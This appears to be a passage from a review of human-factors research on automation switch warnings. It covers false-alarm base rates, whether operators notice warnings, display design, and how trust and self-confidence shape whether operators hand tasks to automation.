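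Twice a second, a model estimated the chance that a drone would fly into a hazard, based on how long the student had taken to look at the objects involved, how often the student had looked at irrelevant ones, and how much time was left before contact. If the chance was high enough, the hazard flashed blue. The student still had to steer the drone by hand, so the flash was not a warning to switch to full automation, but such a warning could use the same trigger.

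In one experiment, with usable data from 45 students, Gartenberg and colleagues compared this trigger with a simpler one that flashed as soon as a drone's path crossed a hazard. The simpler trigger gave an average of 41 seconds' notice, and the gaze trigger gave 27. The number of drones damaged didn't differ reliably between the two. With the simpler trigger, students more often looked at the problem, turned to something else and didn't get back in time. There was some sign that they more often failed to look at all with the gaze trigger (p = .07).

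An earlier warning is also more likely to be wrong, because the threat has more time to disappear. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* makes this point about alerts that tell drivers an ambulance is approaching. Workload can change just as fast. A warning 30 seconds before an expected overload gives the operator time to hand over a task in an orderly way, but the overload may never happen.

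### Why most warnings can be wrong

To count errors, researchers divide the work into intervals and record for each one whether a switch was needed and whether the system warned. A warning is a hit if a switch was needed and a false alarm if it wasn't. A needed switch with no warning is a miss. The hit rate is the share of intervals needing a switch in which the system warned, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other intervals in which it warned.

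Neither rate gives an operator what he or she most needs to know when the light comes on, which is how likely the warning is to be right. That also depends on the base rate, meaning how often a switch is needed at all:

share of warnings that are right = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose an operator needs to switch in 5% of intervals. The trigger catches 90% of these and wrongly fires in 10% of the rest. In 1,000 intervals, it gives 45 correct warnings (90% of 50) and 95 false ones (10% of 950), so only 45 of the 140 warnings, or about 32%, are correct. The table shows what happens when the designer changes the trigger.

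| Trigger | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (90% hits, 10% false alarms) | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Catches every needed switch | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Better measurement (90% hits, 1% false alarms) | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| Same measurement, higher limit (59% hits, 1% false alarms) | 30 | 9.5 | 76% |

Cutting false alarms makes the warnings much more believable, while catching the last few needed switches has almost no effect. But a designer can't get from the first row to the third just by raising the limit. Measurements are usually assumed to form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for intervals that need a switch and one for the rest. Under that assumption, a limit high enough to reduce false alarms to 1% also misses 41% of the needed switches.

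The base rate matters just as much. If the operator needed to switch in 25% of intervals, 75% of the original trigger's warnings would be correct. Experiments tend to keep people busy, so a trigger that seems trustworthy in the laboratory could give mostly false warnings on a quiet shift.

In Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, student pilots did a tracking task while an alert warned them of aircraft on course to come within three miles. The simple on-off version of the alert classified 60 of 80 aircraft correctly in both experiments, but with different limits. With the higher limit, it gave 36 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 78% of its alerts were right. With the lower limit, it gave 42 correct alerts and 16 false ones, so 72% were right. But more than half of the aircraft were real conflicts. With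 the same hit and false-alarm rates and a base rate of 5%, only about 12% and 9% of the alerts would have been right.

Alerts in real control rooms are often wrong too. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the US centres that handle aircraft between airports. They based the estimates partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded, so they may have counted some valid alerts as nuisances because controllers ignored them.

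Designers accept many false alarms because they fear misses more. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, call this the fail-safe approach. It makes sense for a collision alert, because a miss can kill people. It is often less justified for a warning to switch to full automation, because after a miss the operator continues by hand and may cope.

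Switch warnings are also harder to score as right or wrong than warnings that two aircraft will pass too close. You can measure the distance between aircraft, but a switch was needed only if the operator would have done worse without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes. The reports on the Army and NASA experiments don't give the number of wrong warnings.

### What false alarms do to later responses

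Meyer suggested distinguishing two responses to a warning system in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting when the warning comes on. Reliance is taking silence to mean that all is well. "Relying on silence" is a clearer name, because "reliance" can also mean how long an operator leaves automation on. An operator who relies on silence stops checking whether it is time to switch and waits for the warning.

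In principle, false alarms should mainly make operators less likely to comply with warnings, and misses should mainly make them less likely to rely on the absence of a warning. The drop in compliance after false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect. The evidence for it is mixed and comes from hazard alerts and target detection, not from warnings to switch to full automation.

Wickens and Colcombe found that pilots complied less when the limit was lower and false alerts were more common, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Responding more slowly may have helped them, since it is easier to tell whether two aircraft will conflict as the aircraft get closer. The pilots could probably also pay more attention to tracking because the system missed only 4 conflicts instead of 10. These were two separate experiments, though, so other differences between them could have contributed.

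Gartenberg and colleagues tested accuracy more directly in another experiment with the simulated drones, with usable data from 22 students. For half the students, the flash marked the hazard that a drone was about to enter. For the rest, the flash was just as well timed but marked a hazard chosen at random.

| | Accurate cue | Random cue |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the flashing hazard | 60.6% | 25.2% |
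| Dealt with the real danger, once they had looked at it | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Average number of times drones took damage | 1.86 | 3.95 |

Gartenberg and colleagues interpret the first two rows as a sign that students trusted the accurate cue more. The first row probably exaggerates the difference in trust, because the accurate cue appeared beside a drone that needed attention, where students had reason to look anyway, while the random cue could appear anywhere on the map. The second row is better evidence, although students with the random cue may have done worse only because they had wasted time on the wrong hazard.

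A single false alarm may be enough to slow drivers' later responses. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received only true alerts moved over more quickly at the third emergency vehicle than drivers who had received at least one false alert. There was no detectable difference between drivers who had received one false alert and those who had received two. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a similar pattern, in which participants ignored the warnings once they included false alarms, whether or not the system was highly reliable. It also notes that some earlier simulator studies found that compliance falls as false alarms increase, while others found that it stays about the same.

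The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from real air traffic control work. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Controllers often acted before the alert came on.

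Five facilities is a small sample, but the last finding suggests why false alerts did so little harm. Controllers watch the aircraft themselves, so they can check an alert at a glance and don't depend on it to find conflicts. Operators who get a switch warning have no such display of their own workload. They can only check the warning against how the work seems to be going, and an overloaded operator may judge that poorly.

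Operators may also mistake valid switch warnings for false ones. An operator who ignores a warning and avoids disaster for the next minute will probably conclude that it was unnecessary, even if handing over the task would have improved the result. Operators who follow the warning never find out what would have happened otherwise. Such misjudgments could make operators lose trust in switch warnings faster than the real error rate justifies, but the experiments described here don't test this.

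### Telling users about the errors

If false alarms make people distrust a system, telling them in advance what errors to expect might help. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 70 people, mostly students, who looked for mines in sonar images. This was again target detection, with no task to hand over. An aid drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. It had two settings, and was right on 83% of images at both. One setting gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines, while the other gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told half of the participants which setting was in use and what to expect from it.

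The informed participants trusted the aid more. The setting made no reliable difference to trust, although Knocton and colleagues write in their conclusion that false alarms reduced the uninformed group's trust. The uninformed participants didn't show a cry-wolf effect. They reported more mines when the aid did, while the informed participants' readiness to report a mine stayed about the same. Being informed didn't make participants significantly better at finding mines.

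The two settings may have been too similar to produce a cry-wolf effect. Half of the images contained a mine, so the aid's rectangles were right 87% of the time at one setting and 79% at the other. Both figures are far higher than the 32% in the example of the switch warning.

The instructions also overstated how often false alarms occurred. They gave the rates as 12% and 24% "of the trials", but these were shares of the images without a mine. As a share of all the images, the rates were 6% and 12%. Operators could just as easily misread a false-alarm rate for switch warnings, but in that case they would underestimate the problem. If a designer told them that the trigger in the example had a false-alarm rate of 10%, many would expect nine out of ten warnings to be right, when two out of three would be wrong. Telling them how often a warning is right in the conditions they work in would be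 more useful.

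## Whether operators notice the warning

Operators can't follow a warning to switch, however accurate, unless they notice it. They may never look at it, or the main task may absorb them so fully that they miss a change at the edge of their vision. They can also look straight at the warning without taking it in. A brighter signal may draw their eyes, but it probably helps less when they have already looked at the warning and missed it.

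### Where operators look

The main account of where operators look is the SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe how it works. Part of a display attracts the eye if it stands out (salience), if new information often appears there (expectancy) and if that information matters (value). It attracts the eye less if it is far from where the operator is already looking (effort). The four add up, and a researcher can give each a different weight:

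attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

The red switch on the Army aviators' screen lacks most of the features that help operators notice a warning. It is small and shares the screen with lights that come on and a circle that never stops drifting. It is in the lower left corner, so aviators have to look away from other work to look at it. It also changes much less often than the circle does, so an aviator who glances at it usually learns nothing new. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that salience alone doesn't guarantee that an alert gets attention, because the operator's tasks and the rest of the display also matter.

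An aviator who has decided that the automation handles the fuel tanks badly has little reason to keep checking for warnings to hand them over. Someone who rejects the first few warnings may therefore miss later ones, so a count of missed warnings may include some that the aviator missed because he or she had already decided against the automation.

To predict whether people notice an event, Wickens and colleagues simulate an eye that moves twice a second and count the event as missed if the eye hasn't reached it within 7.5 seconds. A much simpler calculation gives a feel for this. If each look has the same chance *p* of landing on the switch, and there is time for *n* looks, then

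chance of a miss = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of looks that go to the switch | Missed if the warning lasts 7.5 s (15 looks) | Missed if it lasts 20 s (40 looks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 74% | 45% |
| 5% | 46% | 13% |
| 10% | 21% | 1% |

These figures are too pessimistic for a warning that draws the eye when it appears, an effect the full model includes. But they show that operators are more likely to miss a quiet signal if it is brief or placed where they rarely look.

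Wickens and colleagues compared their model with results from 25 flight simulator studies of unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light on the instrument panel. Pilots missed about 32% of the events. They missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when they had already had one. They missed 41% of events inside the cockpit in both cases.

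The 50% figure is probably too high an estimate of the effect of surprise. Many of the studies behind it used a display that draws the flight path as a tunnel in the sky, which tends to hold pilots' attention. Pilots using such a display missed 55% of first surprises outside the window, compared with 33% for pilots without one.

Across six conditions, the model's predictions correlated with the observed miss rates at .73, and each was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate. The researchers chose the 7.5-second limit partly because it fit the same data, so this was not a fully independent test.

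Pilots in an experiment on switch warnings know the warnings are coming, so they are more like pilots who have already been surprised once. Operators who see a switch warning once a month would probably miss more.

### Looking without taking it in

In the noticing model, an operator who looks at a warning has noticed it. *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware* (Li, Li and Lyu, 2025) tested this assumption. In the study, 26 postgraduate students watched a recording of an air traffic control screen for 50 minutes and counted aircraft entering, landing and taking off. Meanwhile, 189 text warnings appeared one at a time in a separate area, for ten seconds each. The students had to record the type of every warning they saw, while an eye tracker followed their gaze.

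Together, the students received 4,914 warnings and failed to record 532 of them correctly, or about 11%:

| What happened | Warnings | Share of all warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at it | 328 | 6.7% |
| Looked at it but recorded nothing | 109 | 2.2% |
| Looked at it but recorded the wrong type | 95 | 1.9% |

Students had looked at one in four of the warnings they failed to record. Li and colleagues call these cases "look but fail to see". That label may be too strong, since a student could have seen the warning but been too busy counting aircraft to record it. Students also tended to look at these warnings later than at the ones they recorded correctly, so some may have run out of time.

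The number of looks and the time spent looking didn't differ reliably between warnings that students recorded correctly and those they looked at but didn't. But Li and colleagues measured gaze for the full ten seconds when a student recorded nothing, and only until the recording when a student recorded something. Similar totals over a longer period could mean that the students were looking less intently, so an eye tracker might still be able to distinguish warnings that people noticed from those they only looked at.

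Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system and asked them what they had seen. When a fault occurred, an automated aid named the cause, and the student could check this against readings such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading was hidden until the student clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

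The researchers wanted to distinguish three reasons a student might follow a wrong diagnosis: the student didn't check all the necessary readings, checked them but decided to believe the aid anyway, or looked at them without taking in what they showed. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the student's decision and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

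| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students using the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Of these, skipped some necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Of these, opened every necessary reading | 11 | 5 |
| Opened them all but could not report them correctly | not asked | 4 |
| Reported them correctly and followed the aid anyway | not asked | 1 |

Only one student knowingly set aside contrary evidence. Three of the four who couldn't report the readings said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much too low. In the first experiment, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they usually did, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

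This is good evidence that people can carry out a check without taking in the result, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers logged clicks but not eye movements, so a student may have opened a reading and never looked at it. The students also answered the questions after making their decision, so one who had just accepted the diagnosis might have remembered the readings as fitting it. Of the 77 students who caught the error, 4 also failed to recall all the readings they had opened.

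These students trusted a machine too readily rather than ignoring its advice, but the same lapse in attention could easily make operators miss warnings to switch. A pilot who has glanced at the same four switches fifty times and found nothing new may glance again and miss the red one. Having seen the aid fail seems to help. In the second experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once before.

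### Drivers who looked up but did not always get ready

People who notice a signal don't always act on it, as a driving study shows. *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) analyzed videos of people playing a tablet game in a simulated self-driving car. Twelve seconds before each of five pedestrian crossings, the car sounded a gong, showed a yellow icon and played the words "Please monitor". The drivers had instructions to pause the game and watch the road when this happened. At two of the crossings, pedestrians stepped out seven seconds later and the car told the driver to take over. At the other three, nothing happened.

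Every driver looked up after every request, within 0.7 seconds on average. Drivers who moved their hands towards a better position for steering began after 2.1 seconds on average, and those who moved a foot towards the brake began after 3.2 seconds.

Whether drivers had their hands and feet ready depended more on what had happened before. By the third crossing, some drivers had been through two uneventful requests and others two takeovers. Three of six drivers had their hands ready after two uneventful requests, compared with all three after two takeovers. None of four had a foot ready after two uneventful requests, compared with all four after two takeovers. The totals differ because some of the videos were unusable. A difference as large as the one for feet would occur by chance about once in 35 tries, but this was one of several comparisons, and the difference for hands could easily be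 chance.

The researchers also counted a hand or foot as ready if it was already in place when the gong sounded. Drivers who had just braked for pedestrians may have kept a foot near the pedal out of general caution about the car, not in response to the request.

Still, eye movements alone would have suggested perfect compliance. The videos also show that, after uneventful requests, a few drivers kept playing for a moment before looking up, and some went back to the game before the request had ended.

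The signal in this study prepared drivers to take control back, which is the opposite of what a switch warning does. It was also easy to obey, because the drivers were only playing a game they could pause, while an operator who gets a switch warning is usually overloaded. The finding that everyone looked is therefore close to a best case.

### Which displays work best

In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) compared five visual signals. Thirty air traffic control specialists, mainly engineers, guided one aircraft along a route on a large radar screen. From time to time, a signal appeared on another aircraft at least 19 cm away from the one they were guiding, and they had to click on it within about 20 seconds. Each type of signal appeared 240 times.

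| Signal | Missed | Speed of response | Accuracy on the main task, compared with the moving arrowheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange-red text | 20 | Slow | No reliable difference |
| Blinking coloured text | 21 | Slow | No reliable difference |
| Coloured text with yellow arrowheads moving in and out around it | 0 | Fast | – |
| Circles closing in on the aircraft | 0 | Fastest | Worse |
| Rest of the screen darkens and the aircraft shakes | 0 | Fastest | Worse |

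People took about three seconds longer to respond to the two kinds of plain text than to the other designs. Blinking didn't reduce misses, although French controllers' screens used blinking text for their most urgent alerts. The researchers recommend the moving arrowheads, which nobody missed and which, unlike the last two designs, didn't disrupt the main task.

It isn't clear which feature of the arrowheads made the difference. They moved, covered a larger area than the text, and were yellow, which people see better than red at the edge of vision. A large flashing panel might do much better than a few blinking letters. The participants were also told to put the signals ahead of the main task, so operators with other priorities would probably miss more than 8% of the text signals.

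The red switch is most like the plain orange-red text, so it is one of the weaker choices. But a signal as strong as a darkened screen would be hard to justify for advice that an operator may reasonably decline, especially if many of the warnings are false.

#### Position

Imbert and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when the signal was farther from the aircraft they were guiding, but didn't miss it more often (18 misses at the greater distances and 23 at the shorter ones). None of the signals appeared close to where people were working, so the experiment didn't measure how much a closer signal would help, though based on the SEEV model it would probably help a good deal. On the aviators' screen, a designer could put the warning beside the drifting circle, where the aviator has to look anyway.

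#### Sound and touch

Sound has the advantage of reaching people wherever they are looking. The gong and voice in the self-driving car may explain why every driver looked up, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test the icon without them. But people absorbed in a demanding visual task can fail to hear an alarm. In the aviators' task, a spoken warning would also compete with the radio calls they had to listen for.

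Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, tested sound and vision separately and together, with 30 people in a simulated armoured vehicle. Participants were more aware of the situation when a sound and a map both announced an enemy vehicle than when only one did. This result doesn't measure whether they noticed the warning, and the map also showed the enemy's type and direction, which participants with only the sound weren't told. Separately, participants were more aware when an abnormal reading turned red than when its text grew larger.

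None of these experiments tested warnings by touch. A vibrating seat or joystick would reach an operator whose eyes and ears were busy, but it couldn't easily show which of four tasks to hand over. It would probably work best with a visual signal.

#### Text that names the action

A colour can show operators that something has changed, but they have to remember what it means, whereas text can state what to do. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 people each supervised between three and nine self-driving cars on one large screen. When a car stopped, a message gave the reason and sometimes added that the car needed assistance. The supervisor could then call in a remote driver, and did so 92% of the time when the message said the car needed assistance. When it didn't, supervisors left the car alone 94% of the time.

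These figures suggest that people read the messages and mostly followed them. The figures don't show how much the wording contributed, because every supervisor had the messages and could also see the road through the car's camera. Calling for help was also easy and didn't require supervisors to give up a task they were doing.

In the same study, leaving out a signal also changed how often supervisors intervened. A timer showed how long each car had been stationary, and after ten seconds the border of the car's video normally turned from green to amber. Bogg and Birrell left out the amber border for a few long stops, expecting supervisors to overlook cars that needed help. Instead, supervisors intervened more often without it, whether or not the car needed help.

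Bogg and Birrell think that the amber border reassured people that the car knew it had stopped. A simpler version of this explanation is that supervisors had learned the colour code: green meant the car was moving, and amber meant a stop was probably temporary. A green border around a stationary car therefore gave them good reason to suspect a fault. But the stops without amber always came at the end of a trial, so fatigue or practice could also have contributed.

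The timer was on throughout, so the experiment can't show whether it reduced interventions. The timer may even have encouraged them. People were more likely to intervene the longer a car had been stationary (a correlation of .83), and several said they had used the timer to decide.

A label such as "Hand over fuel tanks" would make clear whether a red switch warning means "give this task away" or "take it back". But text helps only if the operator reads it, and participants in Imbert and colleagues' study missed about one text signal in twelve. A designer would do better to combine the label with movement or sound.

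### How to tell whether someone noticed

In several of these experiments, people had to respond to every signal they noticed, so a missing response usually meant a missed signal. But an operator who doesn't switch to full automation after a warning may have missed it or decided not to follow it, and researchers need further evidence to tell which.

**Gaze** is the easiest measure to collect without disturbing the operator, but eye trackers are imprecise. Imbert and colleagues counted a gaze as a look at an aircraft if it fell within a square about 3.5 cm wide around the aircraft. With that precision, a researcher could tell that an aviator had looked at the corner with the four switches, but perhaps not which switch the aviator had looked at.

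**Recall** questions during a freeze can show that the aviator took in the warning, by asking which task, if any, the system had just suggested handing over. A correct answer is strong evidence if there are enough possible answers to make guessing difficult. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that the aviator missed the warning, because they may have taken it in and then forgotten it. The questions also teach aviators to watch for warnings, so it would be best to ask them rarely or only at the end.

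Asking operators to acknowledge each warning can show whether they noticed it. Li and colleagues' students had to record each warning they saw, but for warnings to switch to full automation, a "not now" button beside the switch would be more useful. Pressing it would show that an aviator had noticed the warning and declined to switch. The button would add a little work, and some aviators who saw the warning would still ignore the button, so a lack of response would not show whether they had noticed the warning.

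A partial action can reveal that an operator noticed the warning, even if they didn't finish switching. The drivers' hand and foot movements are one example, and a mouse pointer that starts towards the switch and turns back would be another. The absence of such movements doesn't show that an operator missed the warning, since a pilot can see a warning and reject it without moving.

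## Why operators who notice the warning may still keep control

An operator who notices a switch warning but keeps control may be making a mistake, or may be better at the task than the machine. To tell which, you need to know what a well-informed operator would do.

### When handing over a task pays

A well-informed operator hands over a task when the expected gain is greater than the cost of switching:

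net gain = minutes automated × (automation's score − operator's score + improvement on other tasks) − cost of switching

Suppose the automation earns 80 points a minute on a subtask. An operator who earns 60 by hand gains 20 points a minute by handing it over, while one who earns 85 loses 5. Switching also takes effort, because the operator has to find the switch, check that the automation is working and later take the task back. The table counts this effort as a loss of 10 points, which is an invented figure.

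| Operator's own score per minute | Improvement on other tasks per minute | Net gain after 1 minute | Net gain after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | +10 | +90 |
| 75 | 0 | −5 | +15 |
| 85 | 0 | −15 | −35 |
| 85 | 8 | −7 | +5 |

All four operators get the same warning. The one who earns 60 should follow it, while the one who earns 85 should ignore it unless the freed attention helps enough elsewhere. In the second and fourth rows, switching is worthwhile only if the task stays automated for more than 2 minutes in one case and 3 minutes 20 seconds in the other, so an operator in either row who expects the rush to be over in a minute is right to keep control.

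Real operators don't have these figures. They have a rough idea of their own score and a rougher one of the automation's. They have very little idea how much better they would do elsewhere, because they find that out only after switching.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments that give some idea of how closely people follow this rule. Participants could choose whether to turn on an aid that pointed things out but left the action to them. This was not full automation, and nobody received a warning to switch, but participants faced much the same choice between working alone and turning on the machine.

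In one experiment, 50 people looked for one hostile ship among 5 to 20 moving ships. The aid drew a red or yellow outline around any ship it classed as hostile. Participants did 16 trials by hand and 16 with the aid, then eight in which they could choose to turn it on with one click. On average, they were right on 26% of trials by hand and 43% with the aid. Yet when given the choice, they used the aid on only 52% of the trials with 5 ships and 63% of those with 20.

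The people who needed the aid most were no more likely to use it. People's accuracy by hand was unrelated to their use of the aid (a correlation of .007), and those whom the aid had helped more used it only slightly more often (a correlation of .20, which was not statistically significant).

Participants had little evidence of whether the aid helped them, so this need not reflect poor judgement. With 16 trials of each kind, the typical chance error in one person's measured improvement is also about 17 points. Someone whom the aid really helped by 17 points could easily have seen no improvement, and 13 of the 50 did worse with it. The same noise would hide a link between improvement and use if one existed.

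### Trust compared with self-confidence

Operators who can't measure the two scores have to rely on their beliefs about them. Trust is their belief in the automation, and self-confidence is their belief in their own ability. Researchers usually predict that operators will hand over a task when their trust is greater than their self-confidence.

The classic evidence comes from Lee's (1992) doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three controllers that they could leave on automatic or work by hand. Faults occurred in the plant, and participants rated their trust and self-confidence as they went along. Faults affected trust over several trials, not just the one in which they happened.

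Lee then fitted a time-series model, a type of model that can predict each value partly from the values before it. A simple model of this kind looks like this:

use now = carry-over × previous use + weight × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

Suppose the carry-over is 0.7, the weight is 5 and the bias is zero (all invented figures). An operator has been using the automation 20% of the time, and his trust now rises to 4 points above his self-confidence. In the next trial, he uses it 0.7 × 20 + 5 × 4 = 34% of the time, then 44%, then 51%, and eventually about 67%. His behaviour takes several trials to reflect the immediate change in his trust, so he might refuse the next few switch warnings despite trusting the automation.

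Lee's model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use, depending on the controller, and a further experiment with different faults gave similar support. The fit is close, but trust and self-confidence don't account for all of it. The model also included a bias for each person, which matched their general attitude to automation. And where earlier use carries over, a model can predict much of a person's current use from their past use without including trust.

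Patton's experiments used more people and simpler statistics. In one, 86 people did the ship task with 2, 15 or 28 ships. How often they used the aid correlated at only .12 with trust, at −.28 with self-confidence and at .32 with trust minus self-confidence. This difference was the best predictor, but it left about 90% of the variation unexplained.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
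| Correct answers, with and without the aid | 74% | 56% | 49% |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Trials on which people chose the aid | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Use of the aid rose most between 2 and 15 ships. Among people who rated both, trust in the aid hardly changed (3.20 and 3.21), while self-confidence fell from 3.31 to 2.43. They seem to have turned to the aid because they had less confidence in themselves, not because they trusted it more.

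Operators who haven't noticed their own performance slipping may see no reason to follow a switch warning, as an experiment with about 150 students suggests. The students dispatched trucks as they filled up while matching package codes on the other half of the screen. An optional aid showed the word "DISPATCH" when a truck was full. When the codes were harder to tell apart, the students dispatched fewer trucks on time (57%, compared with 63%), but their self-confidence barely changed, and they were no more likely to choose the aid.

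Students who did the truck task by hand before using the aid chose the aid more often than those who started with it. Patton suggests that this order made the benefit easier to see. Letting operators struggle a little before they use the automation might therefore be useful training. However, the two groups did not differ in trust relative to self-confidence, so it isn't clear what the order changed.

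Patton collected all these ratings of trust and self-confidence after people had chosen, to avoid influencing the choice. But someone who has just turned the aid off may rate it lower to justify the decision. Patton also reports a conflicting result from Wiczorek and Meyer, who found that trust affected reliance but self-confidence did not. Their aid was always on, so people chose whether to agree with it, which may depend less on self-confidence than choosing whether to turn it on.

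### Misjudging the machine and refusing it anyway

Operators' trust in automation and confidence in themselves can be mistaken, and operators can also act against them. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three errors. In a recognition error, the operator doesn't realise that both a manual and an automated option are available. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges which is better. In an action error, the operator knows which is better but chooses the other. Later work calls this an intent error.

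Suppose an operator earns 60 points a minute by hand and the automation would earn 80. If she thinks she earns 85, keeping control is an appraisal error, though a sensible decision given what she believes. If she knows she earns 60 and still keeps control, it is an intent error.

Appraisal errors are probably common, because people judge their own performance poorly. In Patton's experiment with 2 to 28 ships, self-confidence correlated at only .34 with manual accuracy. Feedback should help if it lets operators compare their own performance with the automation's. In the experiment with 5 to 20 ships, participants learned after every trial whether their answer was right, but when it was wrong they didn't learn whether the aid had been wrong too. Displaying the operator's recent score beside the automation's would allow a more direct comparison. This should reduce appraisal errors but not intent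 errors, because operators who make intent errors already know the scores.

Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, hypothesised that the more people have personally invested in doing well without automation, the less willing they become to use it. The hypothesis is named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. If this is right, experienced professionals might resist switch warnings more than the students who take part in most experiments, even when both know that the automation is better.

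An experiment can show that a refusal is an intent error only if it rules out honest misjudgement. Cornelius (2025), in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, used a task that simulated soldiers' decisions about whether to fire, with advice from a machine that was always right. Participants who know this can't reasonably expect to beat the machine. Correct decisions earned 0, 3 or 6 credit points, depending on the group. The more points a correct decision earns, the more a participant can lose by ignoring the advice, so a preference for deciding alone should weaken as the points go up.

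An apparent intent error may be a sensible response to the rewards. This could have been the case for Montgomery's students, whose scoring favoured manual work. Professionals can also have good reasons to keep doing a task themselves, such as wanting to stay in practice, and a score on the task doesn't measure these.

### Risk and responsibility

An average score can also obscure the risk of rare disasters. In the first table, the operator who earns 60 gains 90 points by handing over the task for five minutes. Suppose that during those five minutes the automation is one percentage point more likely than the operator to cause an accident, and that an accident deducts 10,000 points. The added risk then lowers the expected score by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 points, which is more than the 90 gained, so it is better to keep control even though the automation would almost certainly score higher.

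*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested how drivers respond to risk. Forty people sat in a simulated self-driving car on a highway and could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. The first drive was in sunshine, and the second was in heavy rain with poor visibility. During the second drive, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and drivers believed that half their payment depended on how the drive went.

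| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took manual control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

Drivers trusted the automation less, took control more often and watched the road more. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers adjust their trust and behaviour to risk. However, the number of takeovers doesn't measure how long drivers kept control.

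It is also hard to say how much of the change was due to risk itself, because the swerves were evidence that the automation was driving worse, a good reason to trust it less whatever the stakes. In a third drive, without the rain or the money, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time, and trust fell by roughly a third. Those swerves were much stronger, but the fall in trust shows that poor driving alone can have a large effect.

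The low-risk drive also always came first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this should have worked against their result, because people usually come to trust automation more as they use it. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effect of the swerves from the effects of the rain and the money.

Drivers in this study took control back from automation. The same worry could stop an operator from handing control over after a switch warning, but a person may well be more reluctant to switch on the risky option than to leave it running, and the experiment can't show whether that is so.

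The study also cannot show the effect of responsibility, because drivers were responsible for safety in every drive. An operator who expects more blame for an accident under automation than for one under manual control has a personal reason to keep control, even if the automation is safer. A researcher could test this by changing only who is held responsible for a mistake and keeping the task and the automation the same.

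### How far trust explains what people do

Many researchers treat following a machine's advice as a sign of trust. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) build this assumption into a mathematical model in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. In the model, trust is the only state of the person that affects compliance, while workload affects only response time. The system can then estimate trust from whether people follow its advice and give them more or less information accordingly.

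Their own task shows how this could go wrong. Participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen, and a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. Suppose a participant thinks the robot is right 75% of the time when it reports that a building is safe. Light armour would take 3 + 0.25 × 20 = 8 seconds on average, which is slower than heavy armour, so the participant should reject the robot's advice even while believing that the building is probably safe.

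Studies that measure both trust and behaviour usually find a weak link between them. Patton pooled correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used or agreed with the automation. The correlations ranged from −.23 to .71 and averaged about .15, so trust explained roughly 2% of the variation between people in use or agreement.

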